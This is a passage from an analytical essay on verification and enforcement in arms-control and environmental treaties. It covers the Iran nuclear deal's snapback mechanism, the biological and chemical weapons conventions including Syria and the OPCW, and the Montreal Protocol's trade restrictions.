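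The same features gave Iran little protection against an unjustified complaint. The accuser could decide for itself whether a breach was significant, without a finding from the IAEA, and the advisory board's opinion was not binding. Companies had some protection, because the returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts they had already signed. Iran could also complain if the others failed to lift sanctions, but taking the complaint to the Security Council would have been self-defeating, because the only penalty available there was the return of sanctions on Iran. Its one useful remedy was to stop keeping its promises "in whole or in part".

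Snapback was also too blunt for small breaches. It restored every old UN measure at once, and Iran had said it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. A government that wanted to preserve the deal would therefore hesitate to use snapback over a few extra kilograms of uranium.

### Three years of compliance, then retaliation

Iran carried out its first obligations quickly. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, by January 2016 the IAEA had certified that Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges. In later reports, the agency repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Iran twice held slightly too much heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected the excess.

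On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. He reimposed American sanctions without using snapback or the complaints procedure, although the United States had promised its "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal. The sanctions also threatened foreign companies with losing access to American banks and customers. The French oil company Total abandoned a large gas project in Iran even though the French government still supported the deal. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to well under a million by late 2019. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to help firms trade with Iran without using dollars, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it.

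Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to break them in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February and reached 60% in April. Iran described its early steps as reversible and offered to undo them if it received the promised economic benefits. This was measured reciprocity, but it was aimed largely at European governments, which could not make their banks defy US sanctions.

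In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback under the deal it had left. It argued, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), that it had left only a "non-binding political arrangement" and that Resolution 2231, a separate legal instrument, still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council's president declined to act. Washington declared the UN sanctions restored, but almost every other government ignored the declaration. So Iran had some protection against misuse of snapback, but it depended on other governments refusing to cooperate rather than on the procedure itself.

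President Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021. Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which Biden had no power to give. Iran rejected a draft in 2022, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. By late 2024, according to the same article, Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in two weeks or less, although building a deliverable weapon would probably have taken several months to more than a year. The snapback procedure took at least 30 days, so it could no longer restore sanctions before Iran had time to enrich that much uranium.

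### Snapback and war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that when the attacks began Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. By the rough calculation above, that would be enough for about nine bombs after further enrichment.

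Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August. They had little time left, because their right to restore sanctions would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October. Their main demands were that Iran readmit inspectors, account for its uranium and resume talks with Washington. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required resolution after ten days but delayed the vote while negotiations continued (Security Council Report, 2025). During that time, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections.

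On 19 September, four members of the Security Council voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until April 2026, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

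Snapback worked as its designers intended, because Russia and China could not prevent it, but it did little to change Iran's behaviour. Iran was already under American sanctions that did far more harm than the UN ones, and it had just been through a war. Iran, Russia and China also refused to recognize the restored measures. In November, the IAEA's board demanded more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran then declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

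American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, advising on verification. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. In June the United States and Iran reached an initial agreement to end the war and left the nuclear programme to two months of further talks, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026). The United States then waived some sanctions, as The Irish Times reports in *US waives Iran sanctions as oil prices drop after progress on talks* (2026).

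The talks did not bring the inspectors back to the bombed sites. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. This was its first such referral in twenty years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). In Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), an Iranian spokesman blamed the American and Israeli attacks for what the board called non-compliance. The attacks do explain much of the access lost since June 2025, but Iran had dropped the Additional Protocol four years earlier, and the board made its original finding the day before the first attack.

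In mid-November 2026, Iran's highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the latest quarter. Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the first attack. The IAEA does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The bombing probably set back Iran's capacity to enrich uranium much more than the deal had, but nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where the uranium is, as inspectors could under the deal.

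### Why the deal failed

The American exit appears to have been the immediate cause, since Iran kept to the main limits until a year afterward. One explanation for the exit is that the deal was only a political commitment, which a single president could drop. President Obama never submitted it to the Senate, where a treaty would have needed a two-thirds majority that he did not have. Ratification would have made leaving slower and more embarrassing, but the United States left the ABM and INF treaties after ratifying them. It probably mattered more that the United States had little to lose by leaving. The deal left most of the American trade embargo in place, with exceptions for airliners, carpets and food, so apart from Boeing, which lost large orders, few American companies had a reason to defend it.

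Critics of the deal objected that its limits expired. Obama conceded in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about thirteen years, as Iran installed better centrifuges. A known end date also weakens each side's reason to reciprocate. Yet no important nuclear limit had expired by 2018. The centrifuge limit would have lasted until January 2026, and the limits on enrichment and stockpiles would still be in force today. By leaving the deal, the United States lost the stockpile limit more than eleven years early. Snapback's expiry date did more direct harm, because it forced the Europeans to act during talks about readmitting inspectors.

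The deal also left out Iran's support for armed groups and did not limit its missiles, while sanctions relief gave Iran more money for both. Trump argued that economic pressure would produce a broader agreement, but it produced none in his first term, and Iran enriched more uranium. Including missiles and armed groups in 2015 might well have prevented any deal. The omission of Israel is harder to dismiss, because Israel considered itself the country most at risk and could attack Iran's plants whatever the participants decided.

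The most convincing explanation is that the deal could effectively penalize only Iran for breaking it. A single government could restore UN sanctions if Iran broke its promise, but if the United States broke its promise, Iran could respond only by breaking its own, which invited more sanctions and eventually bombing. The deal gave Iran some insurance by letting it store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring instead of destroying them, so that it could reinstall them later. But the threat to resume enrichment did not deter Trump, who expected sanctions to hurt Iran long before enrichment hurt the United States.

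A matching penalty for the United States would have been hard to devise, since no group of countries could put comparable economic pressure on it. The other governments could have given Iran more of its benefits at the start, in a form that no later president could take back. Iran could then have relied on the American promise more safely, but it would also have had less to lose by cheating afterwards.

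The agreement of June 2026 has the same imbalance. American officials said in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) that under the draft, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. If Iran diluted its uranium from 60% to 3.67%, it would need more than twenty times as much work to turn it into bomb material, whereas a president can cancel a waiver in a day.

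## The biological and chemical weapons bans

Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and measure uranium in kilograms. Bans on biological and chemical weapons are harder to verify, because a country can make these weapons with much of the same equipment it uses to make vaccines and pesticides. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 set up a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks commercial plants as well as military stores.

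### A ban that relied on trust

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological and chemical weapons in war, but not their possession. In the late 1960s Britain proposed a complete ban on biological weapons. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two countries removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

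The Americans could accept a treaty without checks because they expected to lose little if others cheated. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, partly because his officials saw little use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. Reciprocity would also be weak, because the United States had given up its programme before it had a treaty. It could no longer offer to give up the programme in exchange for restraint by others, and few people would have believed a threat to resume germ warfare.

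The convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this the general purpose criterion. The rule does not go out of date, because it covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But it makes compliance depend on intention, so the same flask of anthrax bacteria may be lawful or unlawful depending on whether it is held to develop vaccines or weapons.

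A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then investigate, unless a permanent member uses its veto.

### The Soviet programme

CISSM reports that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, when it was about to sign a treaty that would make the programme illegal. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization founded in 1973 that was an effective civilian cover because it also made medicines and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes some forty research and production sites, with staff split about evenly between new weapons and work on cures.

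In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible, and no outside investigators could visit to settle the matter. The United States raised the incident with Moscow but never took it to the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then mapped the victims' whereabouts and showed in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

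Defectors revealed the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, left for Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, reached the United States in 1992. He had also headed one of its largest production plants, according to University of Maryland slides on the programme's history (2013). By then the Soviet Union had been breaking the treaty for most of the time it had been in force.

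George Bush and Margaret Thatcher raised Pasechnik's evidence with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, because they wanted his cooperation on German unification and missile treaties, and a public accusation might have strengthened his opponents. So even good evidence brought no penalty, though it did lead to a visit in January 1991, when British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites. They saw chambers for testing explosive dispersal and far more production capacity than any civilian purpose seemed to need. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive. The visit matters for the later argument over inspections because it shows that experts can sometimes recognize a weapons programme despite dual use, at least when it is large and a defector has told them where to look.

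### Why the 1992 inspections stopped

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, with visits to military sites to follow. Western teams visited several former Biopreparat plants in 1993 and 1994. In return, Russian teams visited British and American sites, including some that belonged to the drug company Pfizer.

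The arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s before anyone had inspected the Russian military laboratories, which worried the West most and are still closed to foreign inspectors. Russia insisted on strict symmetry and pressed its own suspicions about Western companies. To the Americans this looked like evasion, because only Russia had just admitted to an illegal programme. Symmetry also meant that Pfizer had to let former Soviet weapons scientists into its plants and answer their hostile questions, and the American drug industry remembered the experience. Washington also had more urgent business with Moscow, above all the security of Russian nuclear material, and did not want to risk Yeltsin's goodwill over the laboratories.

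Without inspectors, it is also hard to clear a country that has done nothing wrong. In 1949 the Soviet Union began falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons, according to testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) says that Russia called a formal consultation in September, which reached no conclusion, then filed a complaint under Article VI and proposed a commission of inquiry. Only China voted with Russia in the Security Council, while the United States, Britain and France voted against. The other ten members abstained, so the vote did not clearly exonerate the United States and Ukraine.

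### The verification protocol of 2001

After the revelations about the Soviet programme, members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty. Countries would have declared their biodefence programmes, their high-security laboratories and certain production plants. An early draft (United Nations, 1997) proposed a deadline of 60 days for the first declaration. Inspectors would have visited declared sites occasionally, asked for explanations of anything unclear and investigated suspected violations.

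In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting could not fix it. Its technical objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a country has 500 plants that could grow dangerous bacteria, and one of them secretly does. Inspectors visit ten plants a year at random. They detect the violation half the time when they visit the offending plant, and they find something suspicious at 5% of the others. Each year they have a 2% chance of visiting the offending plant and a 1% chance of exposing it. They also raise a false alarm about once every two years, so false alarms outnumber true ones by about fifty to one.

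Supporters replied that the protocol could work even if inspectors did not happen to catch a violation during a visit. A country that wanted to cheat would have had to either declare a plant and admit inspectors or hide it. If intelligence agencies later found an undeclared plant, the accusers would have to prove only that the country had failed to declare it, which is much easier than proving what it was for. SALT I had used the same method when it banned the concealment of missiles. The argument is good for large plants but weaker for small laboratories that would never have met the threshold for declaration.

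The commercial objection was about trade secrets. A drug company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a medicine efficiently, and an inspector's swab could in principle carry away living cells that a competitor could grow. Supporters pointed out that the host would have controlled access during visits, and that practice inspections in several countries had protected confidential information. Chemical companies had also hosted inspectors since 1997. American drug companies were willing to consider investigations of specific suspicions but still opposed routine visits.

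The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence work. The reason became clearer two months later, in September 2001, when *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts. The government said this was defensive research into what an enemy could do, and it probably was, but an inspector who found the same things in another country would have reported a violation. The Nevada plant also supports the technical objection, because it had produced harmless relatives of anthrax with equipment its builders had bought without raising any alarm.

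The case against routine visits was therefore reasonable, but it didn't justify offering so little in their place, because declarations and investigations of suspected breaches had value on their own. The draft was weak partly because other members had diluted it considerably to win American support before the United States abandoned the negotiation. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and verification largely disappeared from the treaty's agenda for twenty years.

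### AI and the talks in Geneva

Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group can decide only by consensus, and after four years its most important proposal on verification is to create a second working group to discuss the issue. In February 2026 the United States wanted to limit the new group to the convention's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require their destruction, while many other members wanted a wider scope. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that American delegates also questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in August, although the draft referred only to measures that might be legally binding.

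By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, but none of the text is final until they agree on all of it. They still disagreed about export controls on biological materials, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The final five-day session is due to open on 7 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

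President Trump made a more ambitious offer in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He thinks the speech was useful mainly as a sign of American interest, since no expert expects AI to solve verification alone.

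The Georgetown Security Studies Review calls off-site analysis the most practical use. Members are supposed to file annual reports on their laboratories and biodefence work. Software could compare these reports with scientific papers, purchases and other public records in many languages, and flag inconsistencies. In the example above, suppose such a system narrowed the 500 plants to 20, including the guilty one. Ten visits a year would then have a 25% chance of exposing it, instead of 1%, and false alarms would outnumber true ones by only two to one. But the convention has no inspectors to make the visits. A careful cheat would also keep its work out of the records the system reads, and rivals would have to trust a tool that would presumably be American.

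The proposal has advanced little since the speech. At a lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, listed possible uses of AI, from checking reports to screening orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a long-standing observer of the talks, says that DiNanno mentioned verification only in closing and did not connect it to AI. American officials had published no plan by then. When the August 2026 session opened, its only working paper was from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological sites.

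### How the chemical ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 and now has 193 members. It uses the same general purpose criterion as the biological ban, so any toxic chemical is illegal if a country holds it as a weapon. It also sorts some chemicals into three lists, called schedules, so that inspectors can focus on the plants that matter most.

| Group | Examples | Declare a plant above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
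|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 g | Any declared plant |
| Schedule 2: some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3: large commercial uses | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and pesticides | 200 tonnes for most | 200 tonnes |

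A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. The thresholds for the other groups of chemicals reflect how much a military stockpile requires. An army needs tonnes of gas to contaminate a battlefield, so a plant that makes a few kilograms is a minor concern.

Each country sends the OPCW annual declarations of what its plants make, and inspectors visit some of those plants. They give 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 plants and five days' for Schedule 3. Before the pandemic they made 241 such visits a year. They look for equipment that doesn't fit the declared purpose, compare records with stocks and may analyse samples. Their instruments can run in a mode that recognizes only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so a company's other products stay secret. The convention also bars members from trading Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals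 with countries that have not joined.

Chemical companies helped to write these rules. Their trade associations advised negotiators from the early stages and opened plants for trial inspections. The companies did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they expected regulation either way. By taking part, they could press for workable thresholds and protection of their trade secrets, as Vaynman and Volpe describe. The chemical convention's ban on trade with outsiders gave them another reason to support it. When the US Senate hesitated to ratify in 1997, the industry warned that staying out could cost it about $600 million a year in exports. The drug companies that opposed the biological protocol in 2001 faced no such loss, because the biological convention has no comparable ban.

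### Inspections that nobody has requested

Routine visits go only to declared plants, a weakness Iraq had exploited in the nuclear inspections. The chemical convention therefore allows challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. Like snapback, the rule makes action the default, and here no single country has a veto.

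The OPCW gives the accused country at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. Traffic leaving the site is then monitored while the two sides discuss the boundary of the inspection, and the country must let the team inside that boundary within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. The team may stay for 84 hours. Someone could remove a good deal of evidence in the first five days, but traces of nerve agents and their breakdown products can persist in concrete and paint for much longer.

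Such a right would let rivals search one another's most secret bases, so the negotiators added managed access, a set of rules that let the host hide unrelated secrets while showing that it is not breaking the treaty. The host may cover equipment, lock away papers and switch off computers. It may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If it closes part of the site, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way. In 1984 the United States had proposed on-demand inspections of almost any site, but it retreated for the same reason as in the missile talks. British practice inspections at sensitive military sites suggested that managed access could protect most secrets if the staff had prepared for it.

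No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has for years accused several members, including Russia and Iran, of violating the treaty. The threat of inspections anywhere in a country may have deterred cheating, but that doesn't explain why the United States hasn't requested inspections of the countries it has publicly accused.

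A failed search would hurt the accuser. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a site is illegal, and that inspectors would find proof at an illegal site half the time. The chance of finding proof is only 35%. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still think it slightly more likely than not (54%) that the site is illegal, but the accused country will announce that it has been cleared. The accuser may also have exposed the source of its information and invited a search of one of its own bases in return. Complaining through diplomatic channels is therefore less risky. Each year without a request probably also makes the next one look more like an act of hostility.

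### Destruction of the declared stockpiles

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had the largest share, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. Both countries finished years late because burning or neutralizing old munitions safely turned out to be slow and expensive. OPCW inspectors watched the work throughout. No other treaty has eliminated the declared stocks of a whole class of weapon under international inspection.

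Small undeclared stocks are hard to detect. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which had finished destroying its declared stocks less than six months earlier. Russia denied responsibility. The amount used was tiny, and a system designed to find tonnes had little chance of detecting it before the attack. OPCW laboratories later confirmed which chemical it was, and in 2019 members added Novichoks to Schedule 1.

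### Syria

Syria had not joined the convention by August 2013, when a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad and threatened to bomb Syria. Russia, Assad's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Neither the threat of force nor pressure from an ally had been enough alone, but together they led Syria to join the treaty within weeks and declare about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these left the country by June 2014, during a civil war.

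The Security Council had promised in Resolution 2118 to impose measures if Syria did not comply, but doing so would have required a new resolution, which Russia could veto. Two years later, the negotiators of the Iran deal avoided this weakness by having UN sanctions return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

OPCW inspectors found that Syria had not declared everything, and attacks with chlorine began in 2014. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that no country has to declare, but using it as a weapon is illegal. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to establish who was responsible. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks, and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. They also blamed the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard gas. Russia, Syria's ally, disputed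 the findings against the government. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and that autumn Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal.

The other members did what they could without the Council. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW its own power to identify attackers. Its new team concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such penalty in the treaty's history. Wasil and colleagues give this suspension as the outcome of the case, but it was a small penalty for a government that had gassed its own citizens. The United States had also bombed a Syrian airbase in April 2017, and it struck Syria again a year later with Britain and France. Reported attacks became rare afterwards, but by then Assad had recaptured most of the areas where they had taken place, so the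 strikes may not have been the reason. After he fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors visit sites that his government had never declared.

The inspectors in Syria did their job, and Russia could not suppress their findings because the OPCW could decide on them by majority vote. But the OPCW had no equivalent way to impose a serious penalty. Better verification would have done little to deter Assad, because he could already expect investigators to identify him and Russia to protect him.

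### Design and technology

Inspections may not fully explain why the chemical weapons ban worked and the biological weapons ban, which has no inspectors, failed. The two bans also cover different technologies, and biotechnology is harder to monitor under any rules, which is why Vaynman and Volpe put it among the technologies least suited to arms control.

A ban on chemical weapons is easier to verify than one on biological weapons, largely because of the quantities involved. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of ingredients, so the OPCW can set thresholds and compare stocks with records. A single bacterium that divides every half hour could in theory have 280 trillion descendants after a day, so a country could destroy all but a vial of its stock before an inspection and regrow the rest afterwards. Small biological laboratories also look much alike whatever their purpose, and staff can clean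 them quickly. An inspectorate modelled on the OPCW would have no equivalent of the 200-tonne threshold for deciding which sites to visit.

Chemical weapons had also lost much of their military value by the time governments banned them. Modern armies have masks and protective suits, wind can carry gas back over the troops who released it, and precise conventional weapons do most of the same jobs more reliably. Before the convention existed, the United States had begun destroying its ageing stockpile and, in 1990, had agreed with the Soviet Union on deep cuts. The treaty probably made the destruction more complete, and it allowed outsiders to confirm it, but governments had no strong wish to keep the weapons. The ban failed to prevent their use in Syria, where they were still useful against rebels and civilians without masks.

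Most countries may have had little use for biological weapons either. CBW Events considers it an underlying success that the weapons did not become widespread in the half-century since the convention came into force, and largely credits the treaty. Since members have no way to check compliance, it is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from the treaty and how much from the weapons' drawbacks: they act slowly and may infect the attacker's own side.

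Treaty design probably mattered most in the 1970s and 1980s, when the Soviet programme was at its height, with dozens of sites and factories built to produce agents by the tonne. Visitors in 1991 recognized its purpose within days, despite their hosts' lies. Inspectors with a right of entry in 1975 might well have exposed the programme or forced it to become much smaller. Their task would be harder today, because a programme no longer needs to be so large. The OPCW's inspectorate has made less difference at the scale of a single laboratory. Its inspectors did not find the source of the Salisbury nerve agent.

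## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-depleting chemicals, which nobody wanted as weapons. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and made the bubbles in insulating foam. They are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and their chlorine destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. The gases spread around the world, so a tonne released in Brazil harms Canada about as much as a tonne released in Canada.

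Cheating on CFCs offered no military advantage, but the treaty still faced a commitment problem. Each country bore the full cost of its own cuts and received only part of the benefit, so it could do best by making no cuts while others made theirs. Trade made this worse. If some countries stopped making CFCs, factories elsewhere could supply their customers, and production would move instead of falling, which economists call leakage.

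### The first members

The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze each member's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level, then required cuts to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its limit by closing its factories and importing the same amount. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that limiting consumption as well as production reduces leakage while some countries remain outside the treaty.

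The treaty bound nobody until it had been ratified by at least eleven members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. A government could therefore ratify early without risking having to make cuts alone. The United States ratified in April 1988. Britain, West Germany, Italy and the European Community followed on 16 December, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* stresses that the early members included all the major producers.

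Such a threshold makes it safer to go first, but it gives the remaining countries no reason to follow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had one too, and Barrett finds that it did little to change governments' behavior.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

Trade restrictions were the stronger incentive. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty. The original text let industrialized members keep exporting to those countries, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption. The amended text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), replaced this with an export ban. It also provides for a ban on importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members considered extending the import ban to goods made using CFCs, but experts judged this not feasible.

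Members could exempt a non-member from the restrictions if it met the limits and reported its data. The restrictions therefore targeted countries that kept using CFCs freely, whether or not they had signed.

Barrett's theory explains why such a ban can change a country's choice once enough others have joined. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out the payoffs. The numbers below are invented to illustrate them. Suppose there are 101 identical countries, and cutting CFCs costs a country 10 but brings every country a benefit of 1. If all of them cut, each gains 101 − 10 = 91. But a country's own cut costs it 10 and brings it only 1, so joining leaves it 9 worse off however many others have joined, and nobody joins.

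Now suppose members and outsiders stop trading with each other, and a country loses 0.3 for each partner it can no longer trade with. A country that joins loses the original 9 plus its trade with outsiders, while one that stays out loses its trade with members.

| Other countries that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 0 | Stay out |
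| 50 | 24 | 15 | Stay out |
| 65 | 19.5 | 19.5 | Either |
| 80 | 15 | 24 | Join |
| 100 | 9 | 30 | Join |

The tipping point is 65. Below it, each country prefers to stay out, and above it, each prefers to join. Universal membership is then self-enforcing, but so is a world in which nobody joins. This is where the ratification threshold helps, because it keeps the ban from taking effect until the membership is large. (The numbers are invented, so it is a coincidence that 65 is close to two-thirds.)

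The trade ban works only if a country would lose more from losing trade than from making the cuts. If each lost trading partner cost 0.05 instead of 0.3, the last outsider would lose 5 by staying out and 9 by joining, so it would stay out. It would also stay out if cutting CFCs cost 40 instead of 10, because it would then lose 39 by joining and only 30 by staying out.

A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders might doubt the threat. Barrett argues that leakage made the threat credible. Without the ban, outsiders' factories could have supplied the members' markets and undone their cuts, so members had reason to enforce the ban. The treaty also set the dates for the restrictions, so they needed no new decision each time, like snapback. Barrett reports that members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. Some proposed AI agreements would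 withhold advanced chips from non-members for similar reasons.

### Time and money for poorer countries

China and India did not sign the protocol in 1987. Most of their people had no refrigerator yet, and both governments expected demand to grow. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India was planning to expand its production of CFCs and at first resisted joining.

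The original treaty offered developing countries a ten-year delay if they consumed less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person each year. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have used roughly 330,000 tonnes a year without breaking the treaty. For comparison, global emissions of CFC-11, one of the two most common CFCs, peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. A long delay without help switching to substitutes could have cancelled much of the rich countries' reductions.

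In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich countries finance it according to the scale used for United Nations dues, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. Economists call such transfers side payments. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

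The amended treaty makes the two sides' promises depend on each other. It states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology they receive. A developing country that cannot meet a limit because the help is inadequate can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other members may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem. Iran had no comparable protection under the nuclear deal.

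Donors had protection too, because they could pay in stages. In 1999, for example, the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, with each yearly instalment dependent on verified cuts.

### Limits that tighten by vote

In 1987 scientists were still unsure how much damage CFCs were doing, so the negotiators made the limits easy to change. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and the members can then adjust the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote, which binds even the members that voted against it. Adjustments normally take effect six months after members receive notice, without another round of ratification.

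The original rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the members' total consumption, which gave the big consumers most of the power. Since the 1990 amendment, the majority has had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting, so neither group can impose a schedule on the other.

Members used this procedure to turn a treaty that would have halved CFC use into one that ended it. In 1990 they voted for a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialized countries up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. By comparison, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention need consensus even to set up a working group.

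A government that lost a vote could leave, since the treaty allows withdrawal on one year's notice after an initial four years. But it would then face the same trade restrictions as any other outsider. The withdrawal clauses in the nuclear and naval treaties included no such penalty.

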